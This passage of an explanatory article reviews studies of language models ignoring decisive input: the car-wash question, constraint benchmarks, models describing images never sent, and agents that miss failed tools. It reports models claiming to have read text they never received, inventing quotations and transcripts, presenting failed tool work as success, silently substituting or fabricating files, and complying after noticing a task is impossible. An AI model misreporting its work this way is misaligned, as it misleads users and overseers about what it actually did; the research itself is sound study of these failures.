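| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
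| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away. (GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to the coffee shop even at 100 km.) The pattern is the same as in the invented parcel example from the first section, but here it was measured in real models. The words about washing the car influence the answer, often strongly, but they don't decide it at short distances.

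GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that, like the other models, it doesn't treat the need for the car as decisive, and that it was right only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, so a small push towards driving was enough. That may be true of how it computes the answer. But it favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away and driving to a car wash 10 metres away, as a faithful reader would. Leaning further towards driving to the car wash as the distance grows isn't a mistake in itself, since a long trip gives the user a second reason to drive.

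The better reason to doubt GPT-OSS-120B is that its success didn't carry over to other formats. In Wunderlich's test, where it had to write out its reasoning, it answered correctly once in ten tries.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with a petrol station and a tyre shop. Across all three scenarios, the six failing models answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The tyre question is a dubious test, though, because the user has a flat tyre and the answer key counts driving to the shop as correct. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues use driving on a flat tyre as their example of an action whose precondition fails.

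Distance doesn't always affect the answer this strongly. When asked how to get a large purchase home, four of six models gave answers that met the constraint at every distance. The two curves still had similar shapes, but the constraint moved the score far enough to change the answer.

### Which constraints do models miss?

To see how widely the problem occurs, Li and colleagues wrote a 500-prompt test and ran 14 models on it, ten times per prompt. Of these prompts, 142 describe an everyday situation in which a hidden constraint rules out the tempting option. The constraints fall into five families:

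- Presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the chosen means can't do the job, like carrying a sofa on foot.
- Validity: some precondition fails.
- Scope: the place doesn't offer the service.
- Procedure: a step is missing, or the place is closed.

The models averaged 61.5% on presence constraints and between 82% and 93% on each of the other constraint families. Presence constraints were the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of the presence constraints right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 60.0%, and Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, got 29.4%.

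Models also did worse when the tempting cue was stronger. On 19 situations, each written in three versions, accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue (the car wash is "literally 50 meters from my front door"), 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. This fits the distance curves, and here the models wrote free-form answers.

A hidden constraint applies in all 142 prompts, so a model could score well without noticing it. The average of 84.2% therefore doesn't show that models usually notice hidden constraints and struggle mainly when an object has to be brought along.

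### A right answer can come from caution

Suppose one model recommends driving because the car has to be at the car wash, and another because it always recommends driving. Both answer the car-wash question correctly, but we can tell them apart by asking whether to walk or drive there to buy a gift card. Only the first model will switch to recommending walking.

Li and colleagues therefore built a second test, CORE-100, from 100 minimal pairs. The "active" version of each pair includes the constraint, and the "removed" version has a small edit that eliminates it. For example, one edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. The 500-prompt test also had versions without the constraint, but they differed from the originals by about ten words on average, so a changed answer could have had other causes.

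The measure is selectivity:

S = p(active) − p(removed)

Here p(active) is how often the model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p(removed) is how often it chooses that same action when the constraint is gone. A model that reads every prompt correctly scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always recommends walking scores 0 − 0 = 0.

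Claude Opus 4.6 chose the required action every time the constraint applied, but also 18% of the time when it didn't, so S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82.

| | p(active) | p(removed) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
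| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. A test containing only the active versions, where the constraint is real, would therefore have overstated every model's performance and ranked Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth. Opus usually took the cautious option in both versions of 19 pairs, and there was no pair in which it usually missed the constraint.

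Selectivity counts both errors the same, but they don't matter equally to a user. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to the car wash to wash a car has to go home to get it. A bias towards driving, the more cautious option, could therefore be sensible when a model is unsure. But a model with this bias can get the car-wash question right even if the user's purpose had no effect on its answer.

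Only DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the human raters, but the human score is optimistic. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of five raters preferred the same action in each version, and they calculated the human score from those same ratings. Under this rule, the raters could not score below 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is about what GPT-5.4 scored. The raters were also trained, paid annotators, and a new group of people would probably do worse. The comparisons between models don't have this problem because the researchers finalized the pairs before running any model on them.

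The models were generally too cautious, but presence constraints were again the exception. Across all ten models, p(active) was 0.73 for the 16 presence pairs and at least 0.92 for every other family. GPT-5.4 chose the required action in only 47% of its presence answers, but it never missed an active constraint of any other kind. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed none of the presence constraints.

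### Do better prompts fix it?

Li and colleagues planned 12 comparisons in advance, testing three extra instructions on each of four models. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one comparison showed a gain in selectivity that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. This was a small gain of 0.041, for DeepSeek R1 when it was instructed to break down the goal. Six of the estimates were negative.

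A fourth instruction, analysed separately, was to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the prompt was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 much more often applied constraints that weren't there, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on the active versions hardly changed, so a test without the removed versions would have missed these errors.

An overall score can also rise while results worsen on the prompts an instruction was meant to help with. On the 500-prompt test, telling Llama 4 Scout to list the conditions raised the share of prompts it answered correctly ten times out of ten from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the prompts where the constraint applied, that share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The same instruction improved GPT-5.4's results on the 500-prompt test both with and without the constraint, but lowered its selectivity on the minimal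 pairs. Li and colleagues say they can't attribute this disagreement to any single difference between the two tests.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports a far more encouraging result on the car-wash question itself. Jo, an independent researcher who works on an interview-coaching app, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several prompts, with the car wash 100 metres away. With no added instructions, the model never said to drive. When Jo told it to set out the Situation, Task, Action and Result before concluding (STAR, a scheme people use to prepare for job interviews), it said to drive 17 times.

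Jo also tried giving the model more information instead of a method. When the prompt included which car the user owned and that it was parked in the driveway, the model was right only 6 times out of 20.

The task line seems to have mattered most. In all 17 correct replies, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there. Once the reply contains "get your car to the car wash", "drive" is a much more likely continuation. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because it rests on 20 trials of one question.

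Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), shows that such a prompt is not always reliable. With the same short STAR prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100. But when the STAR instructions were inside the app's own prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one reply, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, concluded that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

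This reply is a good illustration, but it came from a separate manual test and doesn't look typical. In the 20 trials that scored zero, Jo's scoring program found no mention of needing the car, before or after the answer. Of the six correct replies with the other profile, the program detected only two that mentioned the car had to be there. The long prompt also differed from the short one in many ways that Jo didn't test separately. For example, the model was cast as a job candidate and was asked to give most answers in 30 to 60 words.

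Jo's account might still help explain why the instructions had so little effect on the minimal pairs, where each reply had to begin with the letter of the chosen option. A model that doesn't reason before it starts its reply would have had to choose first and list the conditions afterwards. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had the only gain that held up, but the gain was so small that it is weak evidence for this explanation. All of GPT-5.4's errors on the active versions involved presence constraints, and none of the three planned instructions corrected more than about one in twenty of those errors.

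Jo's studies have a gap of their own, because neither includes a trip for which walking is the right answer. We don't know whether the STAR prompt would also have sent people driving to buy a gift card. (Other remedies come up in "How can one test whether the input was used, and what helps?")

### A grader can make the same mistake

Researchers often use one model to grade another's answers, and the grader also has to read the question. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses from the minimal-pair test. In one round, its instructions included a note stating the constraint each pair was about, such as a drive-through requiring a vehicle. Both versions of a pair came with the same note, even though the constraint had been removed from one of them.

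GPT-5.4 correctly graded all 360 responses to versions with the constraint. But it marked 95 of the 96 correct responses to versions without it as wrong. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 responses correctly.

The note was misleading, so we can't tell from this how often graders fail with good instructions. But the prompt also contained the edited question, and the note evidently influenced the graders more. Anyone who grades this way would conclude that models almost always apply constraints that aren't in the question.

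### Impossible tasks with plenty of numbers

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem "salience bias", in which details such as numbers lead a model to start calculating and overlook something the task requires. Their 1,145 test items are requests for help with impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres underwater, and they include figures to calculate with. A correct response points out that the task is impossible and doesn't supply a plan.

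The highest-scoring of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, managed this on 54.8% of the items, and eight models scored below 30%. Models did worse on items that contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues used a model's failures to select items. When the model got a natural-sounding item right, they rewrote it to hide the problem better. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

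Many of the failures were overrides, in which the model noticed the problem and complied anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this on 44.0% of the items. Wu and colleagues say that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a problem, but their calculation leaves out the cases where it recognised the problem and declined. Including those cases lowers the rate to about 56%, based on their own figures.

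They conclude that models have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. To test this, they took responses in which four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked the models about the same facts without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct, as we'd expect from models that had already mentioned the problem. The experiment doesn't cover responses that never mentioned it, where missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation.

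Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to check feasibility first raised scores substantially. But every item in their test is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. The test therefore can't show whether the models read better or just objected more often. Li and colleagues built their pairs to remove this ambiguity.

### Misreading, missing common sense or a bad question?

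Some people blamed the question. In *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky described such challenges as tests of user intent, meaning what someone wants when they ask for something. She said people dislike both models that keep asking what they mean and models that jump to conclusions. She also doubted the point of trying to make a model give an unwanted answer, since "You can make a person do that."

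Someone who asks whether to walk or drive implies that both are possible, so a cooperative listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash, or that the user only wants to look at the place. Some of the 28.5% who answered "walk" may have thought so. But a model that made this assumption should give some sign of it, and models that answer wrongly typically mention fuel and fresh air instead. A model also doesn't need to question the user. It could say "Drive, since you'll need the car there", which is shorter than most of the wrong answers.

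Missing common sense is also a poor explanation, at least for the larger models. When Jo asked Sonnet 4.5, after its wrong answers, how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time, though Jo admits the question was leading. In the study by Li and colleagues, adding a clause that stated the requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the active versions from 80% to 97%, while an irrelevant clause of the same length made no difference. Hints like these would not help so much if the models lacked basic knowledge of what a car wash is for.

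Chris Hay, also of IBM, said that models can go wrong on a kind of question they haven't seen before because they predict the next token, and that the ones that fail are usually small or have "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly support the second point. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time.

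The remaining explanation is misreading, in a slightly different sense from the altered puzzles. The models processed the words about washing the car, and the distance experiments show that those words changed the probabilities. But the models often failed to base their answer on the goal. Applying a constraint that no longer holds is the same kind of failure, because the answer stays the same after the detail that justified it has changed.

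Danilevsky also said that the car-wash question no longer works as a test because "It's been learned". Later results fit this. When Opper put a reworded version to six models, all six gave the right answer, to take the car. Sonar Pro, one of the six, had been right only four times out of ten in Wunderlich's test, and its answer now mentioned the AI car wash test by name. But in July 2026 GPT-5.4, another of the six, still gave the wrong answer more than half the time on the presence questions written by Li and colleagues. One of those questions was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The right answer was to drive, which the ten models gave only 46% of the time on average.

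## Can a model describe an input it never received?

A model can describe an input it never received, often in great detail. The decisive words in the car-wash question were in the prompt, but when a user forgets to attach a photo, the model has no photo to read. Whatever it writes about the photo comes from the wording of the question and from training. When researchers asked for the licence plate number in a photo they hadn't attached, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered that it was a Texas plate, BYR 3342.

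*Mirage*, a Stanford University study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), introduced the term "mirage" for a model's confident description of an input it never received. The study distinguishes mirages from hallucination, the usual term for made-up details, such as a dog that a model adds to its description of a photo it did receive. A mirage can also lead to a correct answer, which makes it harder to catch.

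### Two hundred questions with no image

Asadi and colleagues built a test, Phantom-0, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, handwriting and circuit diagrams. They sent each question as text alone through the companies' APIs, with no other instructions. If a question also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 judged the replies. A reply counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

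The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. The newest version of a model sometimes did this more often than older versions. When the prompt also included an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", as is common in evaluations, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction should have had the opposite effect, since someone looking for visual evidence is more likely to notice that there isn't any.

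Different models invented different details for the same question. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a missing microscope slide as kidney, while Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, and each listed the structures that supposedly proved its answer. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a missing newspaper as Spanish, but as Chinese on a lower thinking setting. It also counted 98 people in a missing photo of a crowd.

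The rates are approximate because GPT-5 checked only whether a reply mentioned a missing image or expressed doubt, so a confident reply that described no image would also have counted as a mirage. But *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models in a larger test that also covered blank and unrelated images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that further training can lower such rates considerably (discussed further in "How can one test whether the input was used, and what helps?").

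### Imagined scans lean towards disease

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a missing medical image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

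Someone whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of skin cancer. We can't tell from the experiment how likely this is in practice, because it used one model and every prompt began by falsely stating that there was one attachment. Asking for a "final diagnosis" also encourages the model to name a disease. The lean toward disease is roughly what we'd expect from a prior, since people rarely publish or discuss scans that show nothing wrong.

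Models don't always invent an abnormality when the image is missing. On one of the Phantom-0 questions, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a missing chest X-ray and said there was no acute abnormality. That could do more harm than a false alarm if the real X-ray showed a problem.

### Didn't the user say there was an image?

A question such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is an X-ray, so one could object that the models were only accepting the user's premise.

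The objection has some force when the prompt explicitly reports an attachment. Asadi and colleagues found that a line giving the number of attachments as one greatly increased mirage rates. Software normally adds such lines and gets them right, so the line is a decent reason to believe that the user sent an image, but no reason to believe that the licence plate is BYR 3342. A model can accept that the user meant to attach an image and still say that it hasn't received one.

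People who forget an attachment, or whose upload fails, nearly always write as if the image were there. A model that detects a missing image only when the user mentions the problem doesn't help them. A sensible reply would be "I don't see an image, could you upload it again?", which doesn't blame the user.

The interface also affects the results. Asadi and colleagues noticed that models in ordinary chat apps recognised missing images more often than the same companies' models did through the API, presumably because the apps have extra safeguards. Adding the false line about an attachment raised the apps' failure rates to similar levels. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on misinformation, OpenAI similarly objected that API tests don't reflect the typical ChatGPT experience, and that sending links to social media posts is different from sending the images themselves.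 The 60% figure likewise applies more to software built on the APIs than to ChatGPT.

### High scores without the images

Companies use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, to measure how well models understand images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and between 60% and 99% depending on the benchmark. The prompts required an answer, so it was reasonable for the models to give one, but their answers were correct surprisingly often.

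This measure doesn't account for lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that is right 75% of the time with the images could keep two-thirds of its accuracy by flipping a coin. For three of the multiple-choice benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues give the number of correct answers without images, so we can calculate the percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images, % correct | With images, % correct | Share of accuracy kept, % |
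|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 |

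Random guessing would get about 20% on the first two benchmarks and 25% on MMMU-Pro, so the models did get a good deal of information from the text. But the paper also claims that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. In these figures, Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on MicroVQA, where it got 32% without the images and gained 37 points with them. The counts may come from a different run, but they show that images can matter a lot even on benchmarks that models can partly answer without them.

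Some of this success is legitimate, since a medical question may come with a case history that a doctor could also use to make a good guess without the scan. But models may also have learned patterns in particular benchmarks or been trained on the test questions. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA when the prompt included the benchmark's name.

Asadi and colleagues suggest removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. This left about a quarter of the questions in each of the three benchmarks. With images, GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

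That drop exaggerates the problem. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49), so the filter also removes many questions that do require the image. The remaining questions, which all three models got wrong without the image, probably include many with a tempting wrong answer. That would explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that these scores are only useful for comparing the models used in the filtering.

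### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To see how well a model could do without images, Asadi and colleagues took a small text-only model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and trained it on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the public part of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a separate, private set of ReXVQA questions, it beat the leading models that could use the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

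The small model had learned which answers tend to go with which questions in ReXVQA. It never received an X-ray, so it isn't better than a radiologist at reading them. To take an invented example, if the correct option were usually the most specific one, 100,000 questions from the same source would be plenty to learn that, and the radiologists hadn't had that practice. The model is less likely to have memorised the test itself, because it came out about nine months before the benchmark and the final questions were private.

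So the result is mainly a criticism of ReXVQA, on which a high score doesn't require looking at an X-ray. It doesn't show that the larger models ignored the X-rays, only that using them wasn't the best way to score well. But it does make it harder to trust a model's explanations. The small model wrote explanations too, and some of them were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. (Why people find such text convincing is covered in "Why do readers miss that the input went unread?")

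### Why did accuracy fall when the model had to guess?

To find questions that can be answered without the image, designers of image benchmarks often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, the model did worse on all three than when they left out the images without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 subjects, it did better without the notice in 23, worse in five and equally well in two, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

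They infer that the model has two modes. When it treats the image as missing, it guesses cautiously from obvious clues in the text. In "mirage mode" it behaves as though it had the image, which lets it use hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing.

The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the instruction matters, but weak evidence for a separate mode. Describing the image that usually goes with a question, and then answering from that description, may be a good way to work out the likeliest answer. A model told to guess might do less of this work. The added text also changed several things at once. It revealed that the image was missing, told the model to guess from its knowledge, and asked for a reason. It also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to use the image. A prompt that mentioned the missing image but didn't ask for a guess would have helped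 to separate these effects. Asadi and colleagues tested only GPT-5.1 this way, and they acknowledge that they didn't identify the internal mechanism.

Whatever the mechanism, designers who screen questions only by asking a model to guess will keep some that the model can answer without the image.

### What if the image is there?

A model that can convincingly describe an image it never received might also describe an attached image without using it, and the user couldn't tell from the reply. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a much larger Qwen3 model.

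They first ran each question with and without its image to decide which replies to treat as mirages. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the word counts), they labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't answer or was unsure when the image was missing, they labelled the reply given with the image "non-mirage-like". They set aside the remaining cases as ambiguous.

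Next they trained probes to recover these labels from the model's internal activity while it had the image. To keep the probes from just learning which topics go with which labels, they reworded each question four times and trained on pairs of replies about the same image that had different labels. Simple probes of the models' main internal state were right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the replies got 65% and 52%. So the internal activity seems to carry a little information that the wording doesn't.

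Ben-Levi and colleagues got better results, 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen, by giving the probe the difference between the model's internal activity with and without the image. These figures are less impressive than they look because the labels also come from comparing the two runs. When the two replies are nearly identical, the internal activity is probably similar too, so a probe could succeed without detecting whether the model used the image.

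The bigger problem is that the label doesn't show whether the model used the image. Suppose a model would answer "no" to "Is there a fracture?" without an X-ray, and the real X-ray shows no fracture. A model that examined the X-ray carefully would give the same answer, quite possibly in the same words, and the reply would count as mirage-like. To find out whether the model used the X-ray, we'd need to give it one with a fracture. A model that admits it can't answer without an image might also ignore the image when it has one. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the labels as heuristic and their main finding as correlational.

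They also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. The model either answers from the wording of the question alone or forms an internal stand-in for the image and answers from that. Their probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions. For Ovis, the text of these questions made the correct answer about a third less likely than it was with the bare prompt "What is the answer?", while the text of MMMU-Pro questions made it about three times as likely. They argue that because the text of VQA-RAD questions is so unhelpful, the model must be inventing an image.

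This is possible, but the evidence is indirect. Training a probe only on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions that need an image did not make the labels easier to recover, as it should have if the two kinds were interfering with each other. There was also no detectable sign of the labels in the part of the model that first encodes the image. The two kinds are proposed as a hypothesis, which researchers could test by altering the model's internal activity and seeing whether the answers change.

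### Essays that ChatGPT hadn't read

Similar things happen with text. *Diabolus Ex Machina* (Guinzburg, 2025) contains screenshots of a conversation in which Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to link in a letter to an agent. According to *aier aier pants on fire* (Clegg, 2025), ChatGPT made suggestions and explained them. When one reply puzzled Guinzburg and she asked whether it was really reading the essays, it answered, "I am actually reading them - every word."

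Guinzburg then pointed out quotations that weren't in her work. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't been able to access the full piece and had made assumptions about it. After another bad answer it wrote, "I didn't read the piece and I pretended I had."

Clegg notes that he cannot verify the exchange. If the screenshots are genuine, the invented quotations are much better evidence than the confession. A confession is a plausible continuation after a user has caught a mistake, just as "every word" was a plausible answer when the model was asked whether it was reading. Neither statement shows what text had reached the model.

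Coates (2025), in *Can we trust ChatGPT despite it 'hallucinating' answers?*, describes a similar experience at Sky News, where ChatGPT made up entire transcripts of his podcast and backed down only after he kept challenging it. According to a forum post, *ChatGPT lies then gaslights reporter with fake transcript*, the episode wasn't online yet, so if that's right, ChatGPT had no recording to transcribe.

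### Failed uploads and failed reports

In May 2024, Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, gave ChatGPT a link to one of his own articles and asked for a summary. ChatGPT invented one. Willison explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that The Verge had blocked ChatGPT's browser from its site. ChatGPT couldn't have read the article, and it should have said so instead of writing a summary.

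Sometimes a model cannot detect that part of a document is missing. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes programs that extract text from Word documents but skip footers, footnotes and text boxes. In one example, the pressure limit in a manual is outside the main text, so the model never receives it. The extraction program causes the omission, not the model, but the user still gets a summary without an important limit.

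Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, built 200 tasks that separate the failure of a tool from the failure to report it. They tested 11 models as agents, meaning that the models could use tools such as a file reader or web search. They compare what the agent did with what its final report implies:

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal)

Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the condition holds when the report looks like a success but the record shows a failure. Guo and colleagues call this deception, but the condition doesn't require malice.

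In one set of tasks, all the necessary information was, according to the prompt, in an attached file, but the researchers had disabled the tools for reading it. GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of the tasks, and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. The other models were in between. Models did even worse when they could open the file but it lacked the information they needed. In another set, the researchers put a readable file with a similar name next to the unreadable one, and GLM-4.5 used the readable one without disclosing it 90% of the time. When a download was impossible, some models created a fake copy of the missing file.

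These failures are harder to excuse than a mirage. With a missing image, the model has to notice that something is absent, but a broken tool usually returns an error message, which becomes part of the prompt. An agent that answers as if the file had opened is overriding a decisive detail. In one *DecepEval* (2026) test, a download returns a "404" error, and the agent should say so and leave the task marked as unverified. Guo and colleagues made honest reporting harder in some tasks by requiring a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice answer, and found that strict formats increased the failure rate.

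Developers can reduce the problem through training. For GPT-5, OpenAI removed important content from training requests, disabled tools, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. According to the GPT-5 system card (August 2025), the thinking version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers to 9% of questions about missing charts, compared with 87% for the older o3. When browsing tools were broken, the rates were 11% and 61%.

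OpenAI's test of missing images closely resembles the training, so we shouldn't expect equally low rates elsewhere. GPT-5, one of the models Asadi and colleagues tested, wrote the report on the missing chest X-ray. We also don't know how often models describe missing images in everyday use. OpenAI's automated monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's in a representative sample of real conversations, but those figures cover every kind of deception it checked for, including fairly minor ones.

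## How does learning to predict text produce these shortcuts?

In most of the failures described so far, the model's answer fits the usual version of the question. Walking is the usual advice for a 50-metre trip, "his mother" is the usual answer to the surgeon riddle, and a diagnosis is the usual response to a question about a scan. Pretraining is an obvious possible cause, because a network that learns to predict text learns what usually comes next.

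McCoy and colleagues made this argument in *Embers of Autoregression*, the 2023 paper with the letter-counting example. (Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.) They ask what problem a system was shaped to solve, then look for trouble where people use it for something else. For example, the human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, and people, who walk on two, get back pain. Similarly, language models spend most of their training predicting internet text, but people ask them to count letters and decode messages. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do these tasks better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if probability is irrelevant to them.

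Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last factor is the prior. In a task like decoding, only one output fits each input, so the first factor on the right should be zero for every other output, and the prior should make no difference. But a network learns only an approximation of that factor, so some near misses keep a little probability, and the prior can lift one of them above the correct answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave roughly as if they did this calculation, not that they do it internally. They also claim only that improbable answers are harder for models to produce, not impossible.

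### Decoding a cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which people use on forums to hide spoilers, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" To decode a message, you shift every letter back by the same number of places, whatever the message means.

McCoy and colleagues prepared three sets of 100 sentences. The first came from a news site and included "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, they shuffled the words within each sentence of the second set, except the first and last. They checked that the three sets were about equally improbable in their coded form. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

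Lack of practice could also explain this drop, since GPT-4 may have seen fewer rare words in code during training. The errors are stronger evidence of the prior's influence. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word in an ordinary sentence, GPT-4 turned "a bridge of their owl" back into "a bridge of their own" and a "monument" into a "moment". It produced the likelier sentence more often than the correct one, which lack of practice alone wouldn't explain. As McCoy and colleagues point out, the same tendency is useful when the odd word really is a typo.

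Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences correctly 82% of the time when the letters were shifted by 1, 76% when they were shifted by 3, and at least half the time when they were shifted by 13. These are the three most common shifts in a large sample of web text. With every other shift, it was right less than 3% of the time, although the prompt stated the shift and included an example. With a shift of 10, some of its answers had almost nothing to do with the message. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be, that is the question", and continued with the soliloquy.

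The rare shifts might just be harder, and sorting helps control for difficulty. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. With numbers, where "ascending order" and "descending order" are about equally common, it scored 82% for ascending and 80% for descending, so sorting backwards isn't especially difficult in itself.

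Some of these errors are not unfaithful reading. GPT-4 had probably never properly learned to decode a shift of 2, which is a lack of skill even if the shift's rarity caused it. The error in the "owl" sentence is more like those on the altered riddles, because GPT-4 could often decode that cipher but still replaced the one unexpected word.

### Did later models lose the effect?

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same kinds of effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) then tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

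o1 did much better on rare tasks. GPT-4 could form a word from the first letters of a list 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. The effect of probable answers remained, though. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable, a gap of 45 points compared with GPT-4's 38.

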